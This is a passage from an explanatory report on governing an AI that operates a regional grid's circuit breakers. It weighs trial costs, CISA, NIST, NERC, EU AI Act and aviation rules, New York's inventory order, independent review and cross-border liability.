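Delay also does harm. If self-driving cars have as few serious crashes as Waymo's figures suggest, every month of unnecessary testing allows injuries that the cars would have prevented. On a grid, dispatchers may miss an overload that an AI would have relieved, or pay for expensive local power when a switching order would have been enough.

The company can compare the cost of a trial with the damage it would be expected to prevent. Suppose that letting the AI act alone on the 30 lines would save $200,000 a year, so a six-month trial costs $100,000 in lost savings. The company thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is unsafe, in which case it would cause an average of $3 million in damage a year. The expected damage from skipping the trial is then $150,000 over the six months, so the trial is worthwhile. If the chance is only 5%, the expected damage falls to $75,000,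 and the trial seems too expensive.

However, an unsafe AI remains unsafe after the six months. If the company would need a year to discover the problem without a trial, the expected damage doubles to $150,000, and the trial is worthwhile again. Whether the trial is worthwhile depends on the initial estimate of danger, which is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

Moving too quickly can also cause delay. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017), inspired by the testing of autonomous vehicles, looks for the test schedule most likely to establish confidence in a system's safety. Overly aggressive testing can cause hazardous events that reduce confidence. A blackout caused by the regional grid's AI could set the programme back by years.

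The argument against waiting is also weaker for this grid than for cars, because dispatchers can use the AI's advice during the trial. The company loses only the extra benefit of letting the AI act alone. It should still write down what it loses each month by waiting and set a date for the next decision, so that a hold doesn't continue just because nobody reviews it.

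## Check the decision against laws, regulators and outside reviewers

So far, the regional grid company has written its own gates and judged its own AI by them. Whether anyone else can overrule the company depends on where its grid is. In late 2026, few rules would require it to get approval before its AI acts.

| Rule or guide | Who has to follow it | Evidence required before AI may act | Power to refuse or withdraw |
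|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance from CISA and its partners | Nobody; it is advice to infrastructure owners and operators | Recommended tests away from live equipment | None |
| Planned profile from NIST, the US standards institute | Nobody | Not settled in the April 2026 concept note | None |
| NERC's reliability standards | Grid companies in North America | None specific to AI | Fines and orders to correct a breach |
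| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | The supplier's own assessment | Authorities can restrict or withdraw a system |
| New York's September 2026 order | The state's electric, gas and water utilities | None; utilities list their uses and policies | It is an inquiry, not an approval process |
| Aircraft certification | Manufacturers and airlines | Evidence that the regulator accepts | Both |

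The table omits some much-publicised American rules and commitments because they apply to AI developers and don't settle whether a grid company may connect a model to its breakers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes state laws that require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six technology companies promised the White House, in an accord signed in September, to hire outside auditors.

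### Advice from CISA and its partners

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners wrote their December 2025 guidance for the people who run infrastructure, so it addresses the right decision, but following it is voluntary.

The agencies recommend that operators first test an AI on equipment set aside for testing, where simple models let engineers try many versions quickly, and then on more realistic equipment, including hardware in the loop. The AI should go into live operation for further tests only after "sufficient" testing elsewhere, but the agencies don't define "sufficient". They suggest virtual controllers as a quicker method when a test doesn't need to model physical effects. The regional grid couldn't use this method because its engineers most need to know the physical effects of a switching order.

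The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, but this doesn't rule out such control. An AI that acts alone on ten lightly loaded lines in calm weather arguably complies, but a vendor could make the same argument about a hundred lines. More usefully, the agencies recommend points at which a person has to step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a separate sensor or a change in the system's state. They warn that problems with active control can escalate before operators notice them, so on a grid these points have to come before an order goes out.

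Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's output falls below a safety standard. The regional grid's demotion rule only partly does this. After three dangerous orders in 28 days, the AI stops acting alone but still proposes them, and a tired dispatcher may approve a bad one. The company needs a second threshold for turning the AI off entirely, perhaps two more dangerous proposals in the next 28 days. An AI that averages five dangerous orders a year would reach that threshold by chance about 6% of the time, compared with about 45% for one that averages 20.

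The agencies recommend favoring designs that send data out of the control network and give the AI no standing way back in. This suits an advisory tool, but an AI that operates breakers has to send orders into the network, so giving it that authority may also open a route for attackers. The company could reduce the risk by having the AI leave its orders outside the network for the checker inside to collect.

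The agencies are blunter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Control-system suppliers take a similar position, ruling out generative AI in the most critical systems. The agencies also list cascading failure from tighter coupling among the possible effects of unreliable AI, which is in line with Perrow's argument. But their worked examples concern predictive maintenance. In one, a fictional company wants 30 days' warning of generator failures, and the stated risk is that it will replace equipment too early. A grid company would have to work out its own pass marks for an AI that opens and closes breakers.

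### American rules still being written

NIST has a general, voluntary framework for managing AI risks and plans to adapt it for infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a guide that would help operators tell suppliers what they need in terms engineers can act on. It would cover repeatable behaviour, explanations, fail-safe operation and systems that lose performance gradually instead of collapsing. One example is a monitoring system that checks for conditions outside the range engineers have verified, much like the regional grid's gate for unfamiliar readings.

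The concept note sets no thresholds, and Sheh and Stanley were still asking for use cases, common points of confusion and gaps in existing advice. NIST's *Concept Note* page invites participants from the whole supply chain, including vendors, and lists greater confidence to deploy AI agents as one of the goals. That goal is reasonable for an agency supporting American technology, but the finished guide may be less helpful to an assessor who needs grounds for refusal than to one who needs grounds for approval.

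NERC's reliability standards, unlike NIST's framework, are binding. They require certified operators in the control room and an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes, whatever software a company uses. If the regional grid's AI causes a violation, the company is as responsible as it would be for a dispatcher's mistake.

The standards are mandatory because voluntary ones failed. FirstEnergy broke several voluntary reliability rules before the 2003 blackout. The task force that investigated the blackout recommended making such rules enforceable, and Congress did so in 2005. Companies may likewise fail to follow voluntary advice on AI, especially if they are already short of staff or money.

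NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in November 2024, but white papers aren't binding. The August draft of NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026) lists AI tools among the main subjects of standards work over the next three years. Progress will probably be slow. None of the nine projects that NERC expects to finish under its current procedure is about AI, and the new procedure won't be fully in place until the second half of 2027. A cloud services project with a 2023 project number isn't expected to finish drafting until December 2026. The industry also votes on drafts, and 82% of first ballots in 2026 have failed. A binding standard for AI that controls breakers therefore seems unlikely before 2028.

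### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Warehouses and stock exchanges are not on that list.

It is debatable whether the regional grid's AI would count as a safety component. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which easily covers an AI that could cut off a hospital's power. The preamble more narrowly describes the safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect a system but aren't necessary for it to function, such as water-pressure monitors. A company could therefore claim that its AI is an ordinary operating tool. But it would be strange to regulate monitors and exempt an AI that can cut off power, so a cautious company should assume that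 the Act applies.

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable data, test its accuracy and robustness, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. A grid company that builds its own AI counts as the supplier. Suppliers of AI for infrastructure assess their own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system before it goes into service. Europe's rules on trading algorithms also rely mainly on a firm's own tests, though they prescribe more of the limits.

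Once an AI system is in use, the company using it must suspend it if it finds that the system may be dangerous, and national authorities can order the supplier to correct or withdraw it. If the system causes serious and irreversible disruption to infrastructure, the supplier must report the disruption within two days.

Some of these duties fit a grid poorly. For example, the Act mentions a stop button as one means of human oversight, but on a grid it could only prevent the system's next order. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to deploy early. The duties were originally set to begin on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those for infrastructure to December 2, 2027 at the latest. A company should check the current text before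 relying on either date.

### What aviation does differently

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has examined the evidence and certified the design. The more harm a component's failure could do, the stronger the evidence has to be. The regulator must also approve significant design changes, and it can ground every aircraft of that type. These powers let EASA enforce its refusal to allow machine learning in the most safety-critical functions.

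Regulators can still approve an unsafe system. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and regulators elsewhere had largely accepted its judgment. After the second crash, the US regulator kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months.

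Grid regulators could copy several parts of this system: requiring more evidence when the possible harm is greater, approval of significant changes, the power to suspend, and accident investigators who are independent of both the company and its regulator. Approving a design once for everybody would work less well because grids, unlike aircraft of the same type, are not nearly identical. They differ in their lines, protection settings and weather, and each changes from day to day. A regulator could instead approve the checker as a product, since its design would rarely change, and review each grid's envelope, drills and trial results separately.

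Approval should also depend on keeping the fallback working, with enough dispatchers to run it. The regulator could check this with its own unannounced drill.

For most logistics, prior approval would cost more than it saved. If an AI orders too many pallets, the warehouse has days to notice and mostly loses its own money. Railways are an exception because they are tightly coupled and a bad decision can kill people. Supplies such as hospital medicines are another. Elsewhere in logistics, reporting and investigating incidents, as aviation does, would be more useful than aviation-style certification, because companies could learn from each other's incidents.

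### New York's inventory

As a first step, New York issued an order on September 17, 2026 that gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to file inventories of the AI they use and disclose their AI policies, so the first filings were due in mid-November. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the Public Service Commission will judge those policies against commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance. This could give voluntary guides such as NIST's some force, because a utility that ignores them may have to explain why.

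Utilities will then report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). They must state whether a tool uses classical machine learning or generative AI. National Grid, one of the state's large utilities, said it would provide its inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulatory compliance.

A system's authority to act matters more than the kind of model it uses. The commission defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a tool that sorts drone photographs of trees and one that opens circuit breakers both belong on the list. The most useful additions to the list would be what each system may change without approval, how long people have to reverse a change, and who can switch the system off.

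Twice-yearly reports can also miss what happens between filings. Suppose the regional grid were in New York and the company filed each May and November. The AI began acting alone in the spring and lost that authority in August. The May report would show that the AI could act alone, and the November report would show that it could only propose actions. Unless the company also had to report changes, the commission might never learn about the three dangerous orders in between. If the company retrained its model every month, it would produce six versions between reports.

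### Who should judge

The company knows its grid better than any outsider, and its dispatchers know which readings to distrust. But the company expects to save $200,000 a year if its AI acts alone on all 30 lines, and the managers who promised those savings may be the ones judging the evidence. An internal board like Waymo's only reduces this conflict of interest.

An outside reviewer has less incentive to approve the system but may not have the data or skill to find a problem. The expert who told Wilden that most utilities could not trace an AI's actions identified a problem for auditors too. If the records don't exist, an auditor can examine only the company's policies, and good policies don't guarantee that the AI is safe.

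Independence also depends on who chooses the reviewer. An auditor whom the company hires and can replace has a reason to be lenient. A regulator does not have that problem, but it may be unable to afford specialists in both power systems and machine learning. Engineers from a neighbouring grid have the skill, and they have reason to be strict because a cascade could reach their own customers. But they would be poor judges if they planned to buy the same AI and wanted a successful example to cite. NERC's ballots raise a similar concern, since many voters would have to follow the standard they are voting on.

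The regional grid could combine these. The regulator would choose the reviewers, including at least one engineer from a neighbouring grid with no stake in the product, and the company would pay a fixed fee whatever they concluded. The reviewers would get the frozen model, the simulator and the raw logs, and would try to disprove the claims in the company's safety case. They should spend their time choosing the planted errors, timing a drill and checking how staff classified the blocked orders, rather than running the whole trial again.

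Reviewers can expose careless or dishonest records with even a small check. If the company has mislabelled one in 20 blocked orders, reviewers who re-examine 60 chosen at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one mislabelled order. To find orders missing from the AI's log, they should compare it with the breakers' own records, since every breaker movement needs a matching order from the AI, a dispatcher or protective equipment. CISA and its partners recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from any person or other machine, which makes this comparison possible.

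The company should buy the AI on terms that allow such a review. The agencies advise operators to keep control over when AI features are on and to require vendors to disclose any sign that their AI can take inappropriate action. The contract should also give reviewers access to the model itself. If the vendor objects that this exposes trade secrets, reviewers could work on its premises under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor still refuses, the company should treat the missing evidence as a failed gate.

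Reviewers also need some power, because their independence achieves little if the company can ignore their advice. They could have a veto over the gates for harmful actions, reversal time and fallback drills, where the evidence is fairly clear, and publish their disagreements about the rest.

### Who pays when a failure crosses a border

Outside review matters most when other people would bear the losses. Suppose the AI adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a blackout that costs $500 million, and 90% of that cost falls on customers and neighbouring grids. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, but the company's share is only $50,000. If letting the AI act saves the company $200,000 a year, the company could honestly conclude that it is worthwhile, even though everyone together would be $300,000 a year worse off.

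Real blackouts spread their costs in this way. The costs of the 2003 blackout reached far beyond the Ohio utility's territory, and the task force that investigated it cited estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the United States alone. Customers can often recover little. During New York City's 1977 blackout, a tenant fell on the dark stairs of an apartment building. Although courts had already found the utility, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent in causing the blackout, New York's highest court ruled in 1985 that the company owed the tenant nothing, because the landlord was the customer for electricity in the shared parts of the building. The court wanted to limit the utility's liability. Someone served by a neighbouring company would have an even weaker connection to the one at fault.

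The AI's vendor may not pay either, since software contracts often cap damages at about what the customer paid. New EU rules for products sold after December 9, 2026 treat software as a product, so its maker can owe compensation for injuries and damage to private property even if nobody proves negligence. The rules don't cover a factory's lost production, which could be a large part of a blackout's cost.

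An insurer could also have reason to examine the AI closely. But if it covers ten grids that use the same model, it could face ten claims at once, so it may exclude the event that worries the neighbours most.

Neighbouring operators can settle some of this in an agreement before the AI sends its first order. The agreement could state who pays if an AI's order in one grid overloads a line in another, and require each company to notify the others before expanding its AI's authority. It could also let a neighbour demand that the AI go back to only proposing orders while both companies investigate an overload on a shared line.
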